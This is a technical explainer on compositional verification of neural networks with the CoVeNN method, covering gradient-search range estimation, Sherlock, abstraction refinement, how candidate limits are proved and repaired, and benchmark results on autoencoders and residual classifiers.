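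CoVeNN estimates the ranges by gradient search, although *Compositional Neural Network Verification via Assume-Guarantee Reasoning* calls the result a "sampled region". The search starts from sample inputs and minimises and maximises the outputs of each part of the network separately. The evaluation is deterministic, so repeating a run gives the same estimates. According to the paper, reachable values are likely to lie close to the estimated limits and may lie outside them, so CoVeNN loosens the limits before trying to prove them.

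Lew and Pavone use one objective for all dimensions instead of running two searches per neuron. Their second method, robUP!, starts from a set of random samples and moves each input along the gradient to push its output away from the centre of the sampled outputs. The distance measure gives more weight to directions in which the samples vary little. The method then projects the inputs back into the permitted set and takes the convex hull of the old and new outputs.

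In Lew and Pavone's tests on linear systems with three and four dimensions, adding one gradient step to random sampling covered much more of the reachable set than sampling alone. The advantage also held for a small neural network with four state variables and two hidden layers of 128 neurons, tested with 100 combinations of initial conditions and control inputs. For a simulated spacecraft with 13 state variables, they used 100 samples and one gradient step because more of either brought diminishing returns. They say they can't guarantee that the resulting trajectory is safe, because their theorem applies only in the limit. These systems are also far smaller than a cut with thousands of neurons, and maximising a single distance doesn't necessarily push each neuron to its own extreme.

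### Local maxima and restarts

Gradient search follows the slope at the current input, so it can stop at a local maximum that is lower than the true maximum. In the running example, z1 = |x| has a local maximum at each end of the interval from −1 to 0.8. Starting from x = 0.3, the search moves right because z1 increases with x, and it stops at x = 0.8, where z1 = 0.8. Starting from x = −0.3, it moves left and finds the true maximum of 1 at x = −1.

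A downward search from x = 0.3 reaches the minimum of 0 if its steps land on x = 0. The estimated range for z1 from this single starting point is then [0, 0.8], while the true range is [0, 1]. For z2 = x, the same starting point gives the exact range, [−1, 0.8].

Using z1 ≤ 0.8 directly as the intermediate assumption would overstate the safety margin for property A. The second part would guarantee that 1.2 − z1 is at least 0.4, but the true minimum is 0.2. Property A is still true, but the same error could hide a violation. If the property were 0.9 − z1 > 0, the second part would pass with a margin of 0.1, even though the network's output at x = −1 is −0.1.

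Restarts reduce this risk. If a fraction p of starting points leads to the true maximum, at least one of R independent starts finds it with probability 1 − (1 − p)^R. In the example, every negative starting point leads to x = −1, so p is 1/1.8, or 56%, and five random starts all fail less than 2% of the time. But if p is 0.001, even 1,000 starts succeed only 63% of the time. In practice nobody knows p, and searches that agree may all have stopped at the same local maximum.

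Gradient search can also get stuck in flat regions. In the example with the narrow spike around x = 0.5, the gradient is zero everywhere outside the spike, so a search that starts there doesn't move and does no better than random sampling. The same can happen at a cut placed after a ReLU, because a neuron that is off at the starting input has zero output and zero gradient. Searching on the value before the ReLU avoids this for the last layer of N1, but inactive neurons in earlier layers can still block the gradient.

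### How often gradient search falls short

Measuring the shortfall requires the true maximum, which an exact verifier can find for small networks. Amir, Maayan and colleagues (2023) made this comparison in *Verifying Generalization in Deep Learning*, while studying how to choose networks that perform well on unfamiliar inputs. They trained several networks for the same task and calculated how far the outputs of each pair could differ. They hypothesized that networks that agree on all the inputs in a region are more likely to perform well there.

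For each pair, they used a verifier to find the largest difference by binary search. The verifier checks whether any input produces a difference of at least α, and the search continues with larger values of α if one does and smaller values if none does. They then replaced the verifier with gradient search and compared the results for 120 pairs in each test.

The tests used three control tasks: setting the rate at which a computer sends data over the internet (Aurora), balancing a pole on a moving cart (Cartpole), and driving a car out of a valley (Mountain Car). The table combines this study's counts with the complete Cartpole results from an extended version, *Verifying the Generalization of Deep Learning to Out-of-Distribution Domains* (2024).

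| Task | Network inputs | Gradient search | Same value as verifier | Less precise value | Failed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Aurora, short training | 30 | One step | 70 | 50 | 0 |
| Aurora, short training | 30 | Repeated steps | 104 | 16 | 0 |
| Aurora, long training | 30 | One step | 111 | 9 | 0 |
| Cartpole | 4 | Repeated steps, with output constraints | 56 | 61 | 3 |
| Mountain Car | 2 | Repeated steps, with output constraints | 38 | 35 | 47 |

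On the Aurora networks with short training, repeated steps reduced the number of pairs whose value was too low from 50 to 16, or 13% of the total. This result is the most relevant to estimating intermediate ranges, because both problems maximise a value over a box of inputs with no further constraints. The Cartpole and Mountain Car searches performed much worse, even though these networks have only two or four inputs. Their task was harder because they compared two networks only on inputs for which both outputs had a particular sign. The search had to satisfy these conditions through penalties, and in the failed cases it didn't find outputs of both signs.

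Amir and colleagues describe the values from gradient search as often "significantly lower" than the verified ones, but the table counts pairs and doesn't give the size of the gaps. The size matters because a box that is slightly too small needs only a small correction, while a large gap could make the estimate useless. Their published algorithm makes a single run from one starting point, such as the centre of the input box, and returns the last input it reaches rather than the best one. Restarting from other points and keeping the best value might have closed some of the gaps.

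The researchers tested three rules for using the estimates to remove networks that disagreed with the others. For Aurora with short training, repeated gradient steps still removed every unsuccessful network under two of the rules but left one under the third. For Cartpole and Mountain Car, unsuccessful networks remained under all three rules. Verification removed every unsuccessful network in all of these cases.

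The extended version also tested random sampling with 1,000 inputs. For more than a third of the Mountain Car pairs, no sample gave a negative output, so the researchers had to estimate the difference from incomplete information. Under one removal rule, 12 of the 16 Mountain Car networks remained, including some that failed the task.

Exact verification took far more computation. All 10,080 Mountain Car queries finished within an hour, while 12 of the 24,000 Aurora queries had not finished after 12 hours. This comparison is impossible for the deepest networks CoVeNN handles, because no verifier can calculate the exact ranges at their cuts.

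### Alternating gradient search with an exact solver

Instead of using an exact solver only to check the result, a method can use it to help the search escape from a local maximum. Dutta, Jha and colleagues (2017), in *Output Range Analysis for Deep Neural Networks*, do this in a tool called Sherlock. To find an upper limit on a network's output F(x), Sherlock alternates between two kinds of search:

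1. Start from an input in X and use gradient search to reach a local maximum with value u.
2. Ask the solver for any input in X with F(x) ≥ u + δ, where δ is a chosen tolerance.
3. If the solver finds one, continue the gradient search from there.
4. If the solver proves that no such input exists, return u + δ as the upper limit.

Sherlock finds the lower limit with the same procedure in the opposite direction. In the running example, gradient search on z1 from x = 0.3 stops at 0.8. With δ = 0.001, the solver then looks for an input with |x| ≥ 0.801 and might return x = −0.9. Gradient search continues from there to x = −1, where z1 = 1. The solver finds no input with |x| ≥ 1.001, so Sherlock returns 1.001 as a proved outer bound. This bound is tight enough to prove property A, since 1.2 − 1.001 is positive.

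Dutta and colleagues prove that the procedure ends and that its result is at least the true maximum and at most δ above it. Each successful call to the solver raises u by at least δ, so the number of rounds is at most the initial gap between u and the true maximum, divided by δ and rounded up. Gradient search usually makes larger gains between calls.

Sherlock's gradient search uses linear programming instead of a chosen step size. While the same ReLU neurons stay on, the network is a linear function of its input, and the inputs that keep them on form a region described by linear inequalities. The linear program finds the best input in this region, and the search continues from there. In the running example, a single step moves the search from x = 0.3 to x = 0.8.

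The solver has to consider the whole network at once. For a ReLU neuron with input a and output z, Dutta and colleagues introduce a variable t that is either 0 or 1, and a large constant M:

z ≥ a
z ≥ 0
z ≤ a + Mt
z ≤ M(1 − t)

These constraints force z = a when t = 0, so the neuron is on, and z = 0 when t = 1, so it is off. The result is a mixed-integer linear program, and the best known algorithms for solving such programs take exponential time in the worst case.

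The researchers tested Sherlock on randomly generated networks, with a 20-minute limit for each. For networks with ten inputs and five layers of ten neurons, where about half the weights were non-zero, it finished 91 of 100. It needed an average of 22 iterations and up to 407, compared with a minimum of two. The solver therefore often found better inputs after the gradient search stopped. With five layers of 50 neurons, Sherlock finished 99 of 100 networks when about 5% of the weights were non-zero, eight when about 20% were, and none when about half were.

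Trained networks were sometimes easier. Sherlock took just under ten minutes for a network with two inputs and 1,500 neurons. It also calculated output ranges for a handwritten-digit classifier with 350 hidden neurons when a block of 50 pixels in an image of a 5 could change. The score for 5 was always at least 9.62, while no other digit scored above 5.71, so none of these changes could alter the classification.

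These experiments date from 2017, and solvers have improved since. But using this method at a cut would still require a separate calculation for each limit, and every solver call would include all the ReLU neurons in N1. Checking a single proposed value for each limit takes fewer calls than searching for the tightest value.

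## Turning two ranges into an assumption that can be proved

CoVeNN places a candidate limit between the outer bound, which is guaranteed but often too loose, and the estimated range, which is tighter but may leave out reachable values. The verifier then tries to prove this limit. If the proof falls short, CoVeNN loosens the limit by the missing amount, and the work the verifier has already done proves the loosened limit. Sherlock searches for the tightest possible limit, but CoVeNN doesn't, so it needs only one proof attempt per candidate.

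### The steps of the algorithm

*Compositional Neural Network Verification via Assume-Guarantee Reasoning* gives the full procedure. After cutting the network into K parts, CoVeNN works as follows:

1. Calculate outer bounds for each part in turn, using the box from one part as the input set of the next.
2. Check whether the last box, which limits the network's outputs, guarantees the output property. If it does, return "proved".
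3. Estimate the output ranges of the first part by gradient search.
4. Place a candidate limit between each estimated limit and the corresponding outer limit.
5. Select the P neurons with the widest candidate ranges. All other neurons keep their current limits.
6. Ask the verifier to prove the candidate limits of the selected neurons.
7. Update the box with the limits the verifier has proved, after loosening any candidate it could not prove.
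8. Repeat steps 3 to 7 for every later part except the last, using the updated box as the input set.
9. Ask the verifier to prove the output property for the last part, starting from the newest box. If it succeeds, return "proved".
10. Otherwise, return to step 3 for another round. After r rounds, return "unknown".

In the evaluation, r was 4 and each problem had a limit of one hour.

Steps 2 and 9 both test the output property, but step 9 is more thorough. Step 2 only compares the property with bounds that CoVeNN has already calculated. In step 9, the verifier analyses the last part again and can split it into cases, so it may succeed where step 2 failed even if the box has hardly changed.

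When the network is split into three or more parts, the gradient search for the second part starts from values in the box at the first cut. Some of these values may be unreachable from any input in X, so the estimated range at the second cut can extend beyond what the network produces there. The estimate is still useful because the verifier has to prove the new limits at the second cut for the entire box at the first. If that box shrinks, the estimated ranges at later cuts can shrink too.

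The algorithm's description doesn't specify the step size, the number of gradient steps or the number of starting points. CoVeNN is part of the NeuralSAT project, whose README doesn't list these settings either. Anyone reimplementing the method has to choose them, and these choices affect how close the estimates come to the true ranges.

### Placing the candidates

For each neuron, let L_outer and U_outer be the outer limits and L_est and U_est the estimated ones. The candidate limits are:

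U = U_est + F(U_outer − U_est)
L = L_est − F(L_est − L_outer)

The interpolation factor F is a number between 0 and 1. At F = 0 the candidates equal the estimates, which are likely to be too tight. At F = 1 they equal the outer limits, which the verifier has already proved, so nothing improves. With F = 1/3, each candidate lies a third of the way from the estimate to the outer limit.

CoVeNN uses the same F for every neuron, although the estimates differ in quality. Gradient search may have found the exact maximum of one neuron and stopped at a poor local maximum for another. If both have the same estimated and outer limits, they get the same candidate.

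The candidates also move from round to round, because a candidate that the verifier proves becomes the outer limit for the next round. If the estimate stays the same and CoVeNN selects the neuron again, the gap between the outer limit and the estimate is multiplied by F after each successful round. With F = 1/3, four successful rounds reduce the gap to 1/81 of its original size. If the estimate lies inside the true range, repeated rounds will eventually produce a false candidate.

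### Selecting the neurons

Trying to tighten every limit would take too long at a large cut. At a cut with 4,096 neurons, setting P = 128 reduces the number of claims per round from 8,192 to 256, so CoVeNN can tighten the limits of at most 512 different neurons in four rounds.

An input violates the candidate assumption only if it breaks at least one of the 2P limits, so the verifier can rule out each violation separately. According to the paper, modern verifiers are built to work through such alternatives, and this is much faster in practice than proving the whole box at once. The limits that CoVeNN does not change need no new proof.

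CoVeNN ranks the neurons by the width of their ranges. The paper's formula uses the width of the candidate range, but its text refers to the width found by sampling. Neither width reflects how loose the outer bound is or how strongly the second part depends on the neuron. A neuron's range can be wide because its values really vary that much, and such a range cannot be tightened.

### What a target gives the verifier

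A plain bounding pass calculates one bound for each neuron and stops. It cannot determine whether that bound is tight enough or which inputs need further analysis. A candidate limit c gives the verifier a specific claim to prove, Y ≤ c. The verifier treats c − Y as an output and tries to show that it is never negative. It can then discard any case where a coarse bound is enough to show this.

*Scalable Neural Network Verification with Branch-and-bound Inferred Cutting Planes* (2025), the paper on BICCOS, shows how branch and bound uses such a target. After each round of splits, the verifier removes the cases it has shown to meet the target and splits only the rest. *Bridging Control with Neural Network Verifier alpha-beta-CROWN* (2026) reports that αβ-CROWN can process tens of thousands of cases at once on a GPU, which lets it quickly remove large regions of the input set.

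The number of splits the verifier needs depends on the bound it has to prove. The earlier sum s = ReLU(x1 + x2) + ReLU(x1 − x2) has a true maximum of 2. One split at x2 = 0 lowers the computed upper bound to 2.67, which is enough to prove s ≤ 2.7 but not s ≤ 2.1. To prove the tighter bound, the verifier can split on both neurons, which leaves three cases instead of two.

Cutting the network also helps the verifier tighten the bounds on neurons at the cut. In a proof about the whole network, such a neuron is one of many hidden neurons, which verifiers usually bound only once. When the first part is verified by itself, the neuron is an output, so the verifier can choose the slopes of its linear relaxation and the cases to split to tighten that neuron's bound.

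### Repairing a limit

Suppose the candidate is a lower limit, Y ≥ c. The verifier calculates a margin m such that Y − c ≥ m for every permitted input. If m is zero or positive, the candidate is true. If m is negative, the proof has fallen short, but the verifier has still established that

Y ≥ c + m

CoVeNN therefore replaces c with c + m. For an upper limit, Y ≤ c, the verifier proves c − Y ≥ m, and the repaired limit is

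Y ≤ c − m

A negative m makes this limit larger than c. If the verifier stops with some cases still open, m has to be the lowest bound among them. The cases it has discarded don't matter, because the bound on c − Y was zero or positive in each.

A negative margin can mean either that the candidate is false or that the verifier ran out of time on a true claim. The repaired limit is valid in both cases, so CoVeNN doesn't need to distinguish them.

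The algorithm applies the same formulas when m is positive, which makes the new limit tighter than the candidate. However, a verifier that stops as soon as it has proved the claim may report a margin of zero even though its bounds could support a larger one.

The repaired limit is only as tight as the bound the verifier has proved when it stops. NeuralSAT, for instance, uses several kinds of adversarial attack, which search directly for an input that violates the candidate limit. Such an input proves the candidate false but doesn't provide a limit that holds for all other inputs, so CoVeNN also needs a proved bound. If the only one available comes from the original bounding pass, the repair restores the old outer limit.

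In the published pseudocode, the repaired limit overwrites the old one. The verifier has proved both, so an implementation could safely keep whichever is tighter, which would prevent a weak proof attempt from making the box larger.

### Property A from start to finish

In the running example, property A requires 1.2 − z1 to be positive, where z1 = |x| and x lies between −1 and 0.8. The true maximum of z1 is 1. Interval propagation gives an upper limit of 1.8, and gradient search from x = 0.3 gives an estimate of 0.8.

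The initial check fails, because 1.8 is above 1.2. The candidate is

U = 0.8 + F(1.8 − 0.8) = 0.8 + F

The table shows the first round for three values of F, assuming that a successful proof returns exactly the claimed limit and that the verifier splits the input range before it gives up on a false claim.

| F | Candidate upper limit on z1 | Is it true? | Limit after the proof attempt | Guaranteed minimum of 1.2 − z1 |
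|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.9 | No | 1.0 | 0.2 |
| 1/3 | 1.133 | Yes | 1.133 | 0.067 |
| 1/2 | 1.3 | Yes | 1.3 | −0.1 |

With F = 1/3, the verifier splits the inputs at x = 0. Interval propagation then bounds z1 by 1 on the left and 0.8 on the right. Both bounds are below 1.133, which proves the candidate. The candidate is also tight enough for the second part.

With F = 0.1, the same split proves the claim only on the right half, where the bound of 0.8 is below the claimed 0.9. On the left the bound is still 1. Splitting again at −0.5 lets the verifier discard the inputs from −0.5 to 0, but a case containing x = −1 always stays open, since the claim is false there. The verifier eventually stops with a margin of 0.9 − 1 = −0.1, and the repaired limit is 0.9 + 0.1 = 1.0. This is the exact maximum, so the false candidate gives a better limit than the true one did. The false candidate also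 takes more work, because the verifier can never finish proving it. If the verifier had stopped before the first split, the margin would have been 0.9 − 1.8 = −0.9 and the repair would have returned the limit to 1.8.

With F = 1/2, the candidate is true but too weak for the second part, because it allows z1 = 1.3, which would give an output of −0.1. If the verifier reported the bound of 1 that it found after splitting, the margin would be 0.3 and CoVeNN would tighten the limit to 1.0. If it reports only the claim, the first round fails.

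The first round's candidate, 0.8 + F, is true if it is at least 1 and sufficient if it is below 1.2, so values of F from 0.2 to just under 0.4 work in that round without any repair. Larger values can work in later rounds. With F = 1/2, the second round starts from an outer limit of 1.3, and the new candidate is 0.8 + 0.5 × 0.5 = 1.05, which proves the property. With F = 0.79, the fourth round succeeds with a limit of about 1.19.

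This assumes that CoVeNN selects z1. The range of the other neuron, z2 = x, is [−1, 0.8], which is wider than any candidate range for z1 with F below 1. With P = 1, CoVeNN would therefore choose z2 in every round. The limits of z2 are already exact, so the box would never improve and the answer would be "unknown". Setting P = 2 avoids this problem. In this example, so would ranking neurons by the gap between their outer and estimated ranges, which is 1 for z1 and 0 for z2.

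### Why a wrong estimate cannot make the proof wrong

The estimate affects only which claim CoVeNN asks the verifier to prove. In the example, gradient search missed the true maximum by 0.2, but every limit in the final column of boxes still held for all inputs. A worse estimate can waste time or lead to a looser limit, but CoVeNN never passes on a limit that the verifier hasn't proved.

The paper divides the argument into three theorems:

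- The proof rule for K parts is valid.
- If the verifier soundly proves Y − c ≥ m, the repaired limit Y ≥ c + m holds, and likewise for upper limits.
- If CoVeNN returns "proved" and the underlying verifier is sound, the property is true.

One complication is that the limits in a box can come from different rounds. CoVeNN may have proved one limit at the second cut using an early box at the first cut, and another using a later box. The proof is still valid, because every version of every box contains all the values that inputs in X produce at that cut:

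1. The initial boxes have this property because they are outer bounds.
2. When CoVeNN updates a limit for part k, the verifier proves it for every value in the current box before that part. That box contains all the reachable values, so the new limit holds for everything they lead to.
3. The last proof covers every value in the final box, and therefore every value that the last part can actually receive.

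The third theorem depends on the verifier being sound in practice as well as in theory. NeuralSAT's developers acknowledge that the version they entered in the 2023 verification competition produced unsound results because of bugs they have since fixed. CoVeNN would inherit such an error because it doesn't independently check the limits it receives.

### When the answer is still "unknown"

The algorithm always stops, because the number of rounds is finite, but it may stop without a proof. The property may be false, in which case no valid assumption can prove it. If the property is true, the verifier may have run out of time on the candidate limits or on the last part. CoVeNN may also have used its rounds on neurons that have little effect on the output.

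More rounds would help with some of these problems, but not when a box is the wrong shape. No box is enough to prove Property B, whatever the choice of F, P and r, because the property depends on how z1 and z2 vary together.

CoVeNN uses boxes partly because a lower and an upper limit describe a neuron equally well whatever its activation function, whether ReLU or a smooth curve. The drawback is that you can't tell from an "unknown" result whether a box needs tighter limits or can never work.

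### Violations that no input can produce

When the last proof fails, the verifier may return a violation, which is a point z inside the assumed box for which the second part gives an unsafe output. This point shows that the whole network is unsafe only if some input x in X produces it.

Projected gradient search can look for such an input by minimising the squared distance between N1(x) and z. An input that produces z is a counterexample for the whole network. An input that only comes close may also be one, and running the full network on it shows whether it is. For the false property 0.9 − z1 > 0, checking the second part could give z1 = 1 as a violation, and the search would find x = −1. CoVeNN can return only "unknown" here, but this extra step could let it disprove the property.

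If the search fails, the verifier can try to prove that no input produces z. Ruling out one point isn't very useful by itself, because nearby points may be unsafe too. For property A with F = 1/2, checking the second part might return z1 = 1.25. Proving that z1 never reaches 1.25 would lower the limit to 1.25 but leave the unsafe values from 1.2 to 1.25 in the box. It is better to rule out the entire unsafe region. The verifier can prove that no input gives z1 ≥ 1.2, and property A follows immediately.

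With many neurons at the cut, the method also has to decide which limit to tighten, and it can do this by testing one neuron at a time. If the verifier proves that neuron i always stays below z_i, then z_i can become the new upper limit, and any slightly lower limit it can prove removes z from the box. For lower limits, the verifier checks whether the neuron always stays above z_i. The second part can help to prioritise these tests. In property A, the output falls by 1 when z1 rises by 1 and doesn't depend on z2, so the method should test the upper limit on z1 first, even with P = 1.

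Every coordinate of z may also lie within the true range of its neuron even though no input produces them all together. In that case, no valid box can exclude z, so the method should stop tightening individual limits and either split the input set or add a constraint that relates the neurons. This happens for property B, where the violation is z = (0, 0.8).

We can also use the failed search to choose a constraint to add. For z = (0, 0.8), the closest reachable point is (0.4, 0.4), which x = 0.4 produces. Moving from that point to z lowers z1 and raises z2 by the same amount, so the natural constraint to try is an upper limit on z2 − z1. The maximum of z2 − z1 over the reachable points is 0, and the constraint z2 − z1 ≤ 0 proves property B. In a larger network, gradient search might miss the closest point, and the reachable points might surround z so that no single linear constraint separates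 them from it. The verifier would have to prove any constraint found this way before using it.

All these tests take time, and some may end without an answer. CoVeNN doesn't currently use feedback of this kind. The paper lists it as future work, to find which dimensions of an assumption have to be tightened to eliminate a violation.

### Refinement guided by counterexamples

Other verification methods already use violations in this way. Păsăreanu and colleagues note that researchers have built assumptions for software components step by step, using learning and abstraction refinement. For neural networks, the closest precedent is network abstraction, which replaces a network with a smaller one whose correctness implies that of the original.

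In *An Abstraction-Based Framework for Neural Network Verification*, Elboher, Gottschlich and Katz (2019) build the smaller network by merging neurons. They consider properties that require a single output to stay at or below a limit, so the merged network N̄ must satisfy N̄(x) ≥ N(x) for every input x. To ensure this, they first rewrite the network so that increasing a hidden neuron's value either always pushes the output up or always pushes it down. The rewriting can make the network up to four times larger, but merging can then reduce every hidden layer to at most four neurons.

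The procedure that follows is counterexample-guided abstraction refinement (CEGAR):

1. Try to prove the property for the merged network. If this succeeds, it also holds for the original.
2. If the verifier finds a violating input x, run the original network on it.
3. If the original output is unsafe as well, return x as a real counterexample.
4. If the original output is safe, the violation is spurious. Split some of the merged neurons and try again.

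*Neural Network Verification using Residual Reasoning* (Elboher, Cohen and Katz, 2022) gives a small example with two inputs between 0 and 1 and an output that must not exceed 14. For the input (0, 1), the merged network outputs 16, but the original network outputs 9. The violation is spurious, so the method splits one merged neuron back into two.

The counterexample also helps choose which neuron to split. The 2019 method compares neuron values in the original and merged networks for the violating input, since a large difference shows where merging has distorted the calculation. *Abstraction and Refinement* (2022) undoes the merges that caused the most inaccuracy for the counterexample, and may need several steps to remove it. For a cut, the equivalent would be to tighten the limits that contribute most to the violation, instead of the limits on the neurons with the widest ranges.

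Checking a violation is harder at a cut, though, because z is an intermediate value, and finding an input that produces it is itself a verification problem. In network abstraction, x is an input to both networks, so running the original once is enough.

*Improving Neural Network Verification through Spurious Region Guided Refinement* (2020) comes closer to what a cut needs because it works with regions instead of single inputs. It takes a region of possible violations that the current bounds can't exclude and assumes that the network's output lies there. This assumption narrows the ranges of the hidden neurons, and the method uses the narrower ranges to calculate tighter bounds. It repeats these steps until the constraints contradict one another, which proves that no input reaches the region. The method then adds this result as a constraint when it examines the remaining regions. If it can't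 exclude a region, it returns "unknown".

Network abstraction also has a fallback that boxes lack. *An Abstraction-Refinement Approach to Verifying Convolutional Neural Networks* (2022) explains that refinement must end because enough steps restore the original network, which can't give a spurious answer, but that the approach is useful only if it reaches a conclusion before then. Tightening a box can at best give the exact range of each neuron, and property B shows that this may not be enough. To offer the same guarantee, a compositional method would need to be able to add relations between neurons, split the inputs, or rejoin the parts, and rejoining them brings back the original memory problem.

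Repeated refinement can also waste work if every attempt starts from the beginning. Residual reasoning, from the 2022 paper by Elboher, Cohen and Katz, keeps some of the earlier results. If the verifier has shown that no violation occurs while a merged neuron is on, then after that neuron is split, the verifier can skip all cases in which both restored neurons are on. A compositional method could do something similar with the last part of the network, because any region of the box that the verifier has proved safe is still safe after the box shrinks. CoVeNN's algorithm doesn't carry such results from one round to the next. Adding this would require access to the verifier's internal search, whereas CoVeNN now needs only the bounds that the verifier returns.

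## How tight an assumption should be

To prove a tighter limit at a cut, the verifier has to split the inputs to the first part of the network into more cases, but a looser limit leaves more unstable neurons in the second part. The best compromise depends on the neuron and the property.

### What a tighter limit costs

A two-neuron network shows how quickly the number of cases can grow. Let x lie between 0 and 1, and let

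y = ReLU(x + 1) − ReLU(x)

Both neurons are always on (the second is zero at x = 0), so y is always 1. Interval propagation ignores the connection between them and gives an upper bound of 2. If the verifier divides the range of x into n equal pieces, the bound falls to 1 + 1/n on every piece. Proving y ≤ 1.5 therefore takes two pieces, y ≤ 1.1 takes ten, and y ≤ 1.01 takes a hundred.

With more inputs, the number of cases grows much faster as the limit tightens. Suppose there are three inputs, each feeding its own pair of neurons, and the sum of the three pairs is always 3. Dividing each input range into n pieces gives n³ cases and an upper limit of 3 + 3/n. The verifier needs 216 cases to prove a limit of 3.5 and 27,000 to prove 3.1.

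Linear relaxation would solve this example at once, because it uses exact formulas for stable neurons and the two copies of x cancel. But unstable neurons have a relaxation error that the verifier can often reduce only by splitting further. *Learning to Split* (2025) describes case splitting as a known cause of scalability problems, since it turns one complex problem into a long sequence of simpler ones. The paper trains a policy to choose the next split, which helped the verifier Marabou solve more problems than its built-in rules did and take less time on average, especially on harder problems. The time needed to verify a tight limit therefore also depends on how well the verifier chooses its splits.

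### What a looser limit costs

A small change to a limit can make a large difference in the second part, or none. Suppose a cut neuron z has a true range of 0 to 1, and a neuron in the second part receives z − 1.1. An upper limit of 1.1 on z is enough to show that this neuron is always off. With a limit of 1.2, the neuron appears unstable, and the verifier has to allow for an output of up to 0.1 that never occurs.

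Lowering the limit from 1.2 to 1.12 reduces the error but leaves the neuron unstable. Lowering it to 1.1 makes the neuron stable. Lowering it further to 1.0 doesn't help with this neuron, because the verifier already has its exact output. Each reduction also makes the first part harder to verify. CoVeNN can't target the limit at which a neuron becomes stable, because it places its candidates using only the ranges at the cut.

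### Which limits matter for a property

Most limits at a cut may have little effect on the result. Linear relaxation can give a lower bound on the second part's output directly in terms of the cut values:

output ≥ b + a1·z1 + a2·z2 + ... + ad·zd

As in interval propagation, the minimum of a linear function over a box depends only on the lower limits of neurons with positive coefficients and the upper limits of neurons with negative ones. If neuron i's coefficient ai is negative, lowering its upper limit by t raises the minimum by |ai|·t.

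Suppose the output has to be positive, the formula is 3 − 2z1 − 0.1z2 + z3, and the outer bounds of all three neurons are 0 and 1.5. The smallest output these bounds allow is −0.15, so the proof fails. Lowering the upper limit of z1 by 0.1, to 1.4, raises this minimum to 0.05, which proves the property without tightening the other five limits. Lowering the upper limit of z2 to 1 instead raises the minimum only to −0.1, and lowering the upper limit of z3 has no effect on it.

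A different property has different coefficients. If the formula is 2.5 + z1 − 2z3, the proof needs an upper limit on z3 below 1.25, and the upper limit on z1 no longer matters. Even a single robustness problem with ten classes involves nine comparisons, each with its own coefficients. If every neuron's limits are tightened, much of the time therefore goes to limits that the proof doesn't need.

CoVeNN avoids some of this work by selecting only the neurons with the widest ranges, but its selection doesn't depend on the property. One could instead rank the limits by |ai| times the gap between the outer and estimated values, which estimates how much each limit could improve the output bound. The ranking would be approximate because the coefficients change as neurons in the second part become stable.

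### CoVeNN's results

*Compositional Neural Network Verification via Assume-Guarantee Reasoning* tests CoVeNN on seven networks with 20 robustness properties each. Four are residual image classifiers with 6, 12, 18 and 36 blocks. The other three are variational autoencoders (VAEs) adapted from the image generator Stable Diffusion and reduced in size. For the VAEs, the property requires every value in the reconstruction to stay within a distance β of the original image, even when the input changes slightly.

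Each run had a GPU with 24 GB of memory, one hour per problem and at most four rounds of refinement. The table shows how many of the 20 properties each method proved. "Cut only" means CoVeNN with NeuralSAT but without refinement. The last column counts the properties that no method proved.

| Network | Layers | Neurons | NeuralSAT alone | Cut only | CoVeNN with NeuralSAT | αβ-CROWN alone | CoVeNN with αβ-CROWN | Undecided |
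|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| VAE_BASE | 20 | 43,000 | 3 | 3 | 20 | 1 | 4 | 0 |
| VAE_WIDE | 20 | 86,000 | 0 | 0 | 19 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| VAE_DEEP | 28 | 44,000 | 0 | 0 | 5 | 0 | 6 | 13 |
| RESNET6 | 20 | 283,000 | 11 | 11 | 11 | 10 | 10 | 9 |
| RESNET12 | 38 | 627,000 | 0 | 9 | 9 | 0 | 9 | 11 |
| RESNET18 | 56 | 700,000 | 0 | 9 | 18 | 0 | 17 | 2 |
| RESNET36 | 110 | 1,032,000 | 0 | 13 | 13 | 0 | 13 | 7 |
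| Total | | | 14 | 45 | 95 | 11 | 59 | 42 |

Cutting added 31 proofs to those NeuralSAT found alone, all on the three deeper classifiers. Refinement added another 50, with 41 on autoencoders, nine on RESNET18 and none on RESNET12 or RESNET36. RESNET6 fits in memory whole, so CoVeNN left it uncut and proved the same 11 properties as NeuralSAT.

Memory was the main obstacle for the deeper classifiers. Once CoVeNN had cut these networks, the initial boxes were often tight enough. For the autoencoders, every proof that used a cut also required refining the initial box.

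The choice of verifier mattered mostly on the autoencoders, where CoVeNN proved 44 properties with NeuralSAT and 10 with αβ-CROWN. On the classifiers, it proved 51 and 49 respectively. The researchers found that several of αβ-CROWN's optimisations don't support transposed convolutions, the layers that the autoencoders' decoders use to enlarge the image. They also did not tune αβ-CROWN as its developers would, though they could reuse its existing settings for the classifiers.

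### How much refinement tightened the boxes

The paper also reports three averages: the share of neurons at the cuts whose ranges CoVeNN tightened, how much those ranges shrank, and the number of rounds.

| Network | Neurons tightened | Reduction in their ranges | Rounds | Proofs added by refinement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| VAE_BASE | 90.6% | 31.2% | 2.1 | 17 |
| VAE_WIDE | 80.7% | 21.0% | 1.9 | 19 |
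| VAE_DEEP | 7.6% | 5.3% | 3.2 | 5 |
| RESNET12 | 18.6% | 5.9% | 0.6 | 0 |
| RESNET18 | 6.0% | 5.2% | 0.6 | 9 |
| RESNET36 | 1.1% | 5.8% | 0.5 | 0 |

On VAE_BASE and VAE_WIDE, CoVeNN tightened most of the neurons considerably and proved almost every property. On VAE_DEEP, it ran more rounds with much less effect, and 15 of the 20 problems timed out. The connection between tightening and proofs is less clear for the classifiers. CoVeNN tightened three times the share of neurons on RESNET12 that it did on RESNET18, by a similar amount, but proved additional properties only on RESNET18. One possible reason is that a proof may depend on only a few limits, so the average amount of tightening is a poor guide to whether CoVeNN tightened the limits the proof needs.

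Some of the 50 additional proofs may come from the full analysis of the last part instead of the tighter box. CoVeNN runs this analysis only with refinement, and the analysis can succeed even if the box has hardly changed. This explanation is most plausible for RESNET18, where the box changed little. To separate the two effects, the researchers would have to run the full analysis on the initial box.

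Refinement made no progress on RESNET12, but more time or a faster verifier might have led to more proofs. Nine of the 20 problems needed no refinement. The average of 0.6 rounds over all 20 is about 12 rounds in total, or roughly one for each of the other 11. CoVeNN allowed four rounds per problem, so most of these 11 runs must have stopped for another reason, probably the one-hour limit.

### Changing the number of neurons and the position of the limits

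The researchers repeated the evaluation with different values of two parameters, P and F. P is the number of neurons CoVeNN tries to tighten in each round, and F sets how far each candidate lies from the estimated limit towards the outer one. CoVeNN proved 83 properties with P = 64, about 95 with P = 128, and either 91 or 92, depending on F, with P = 256.

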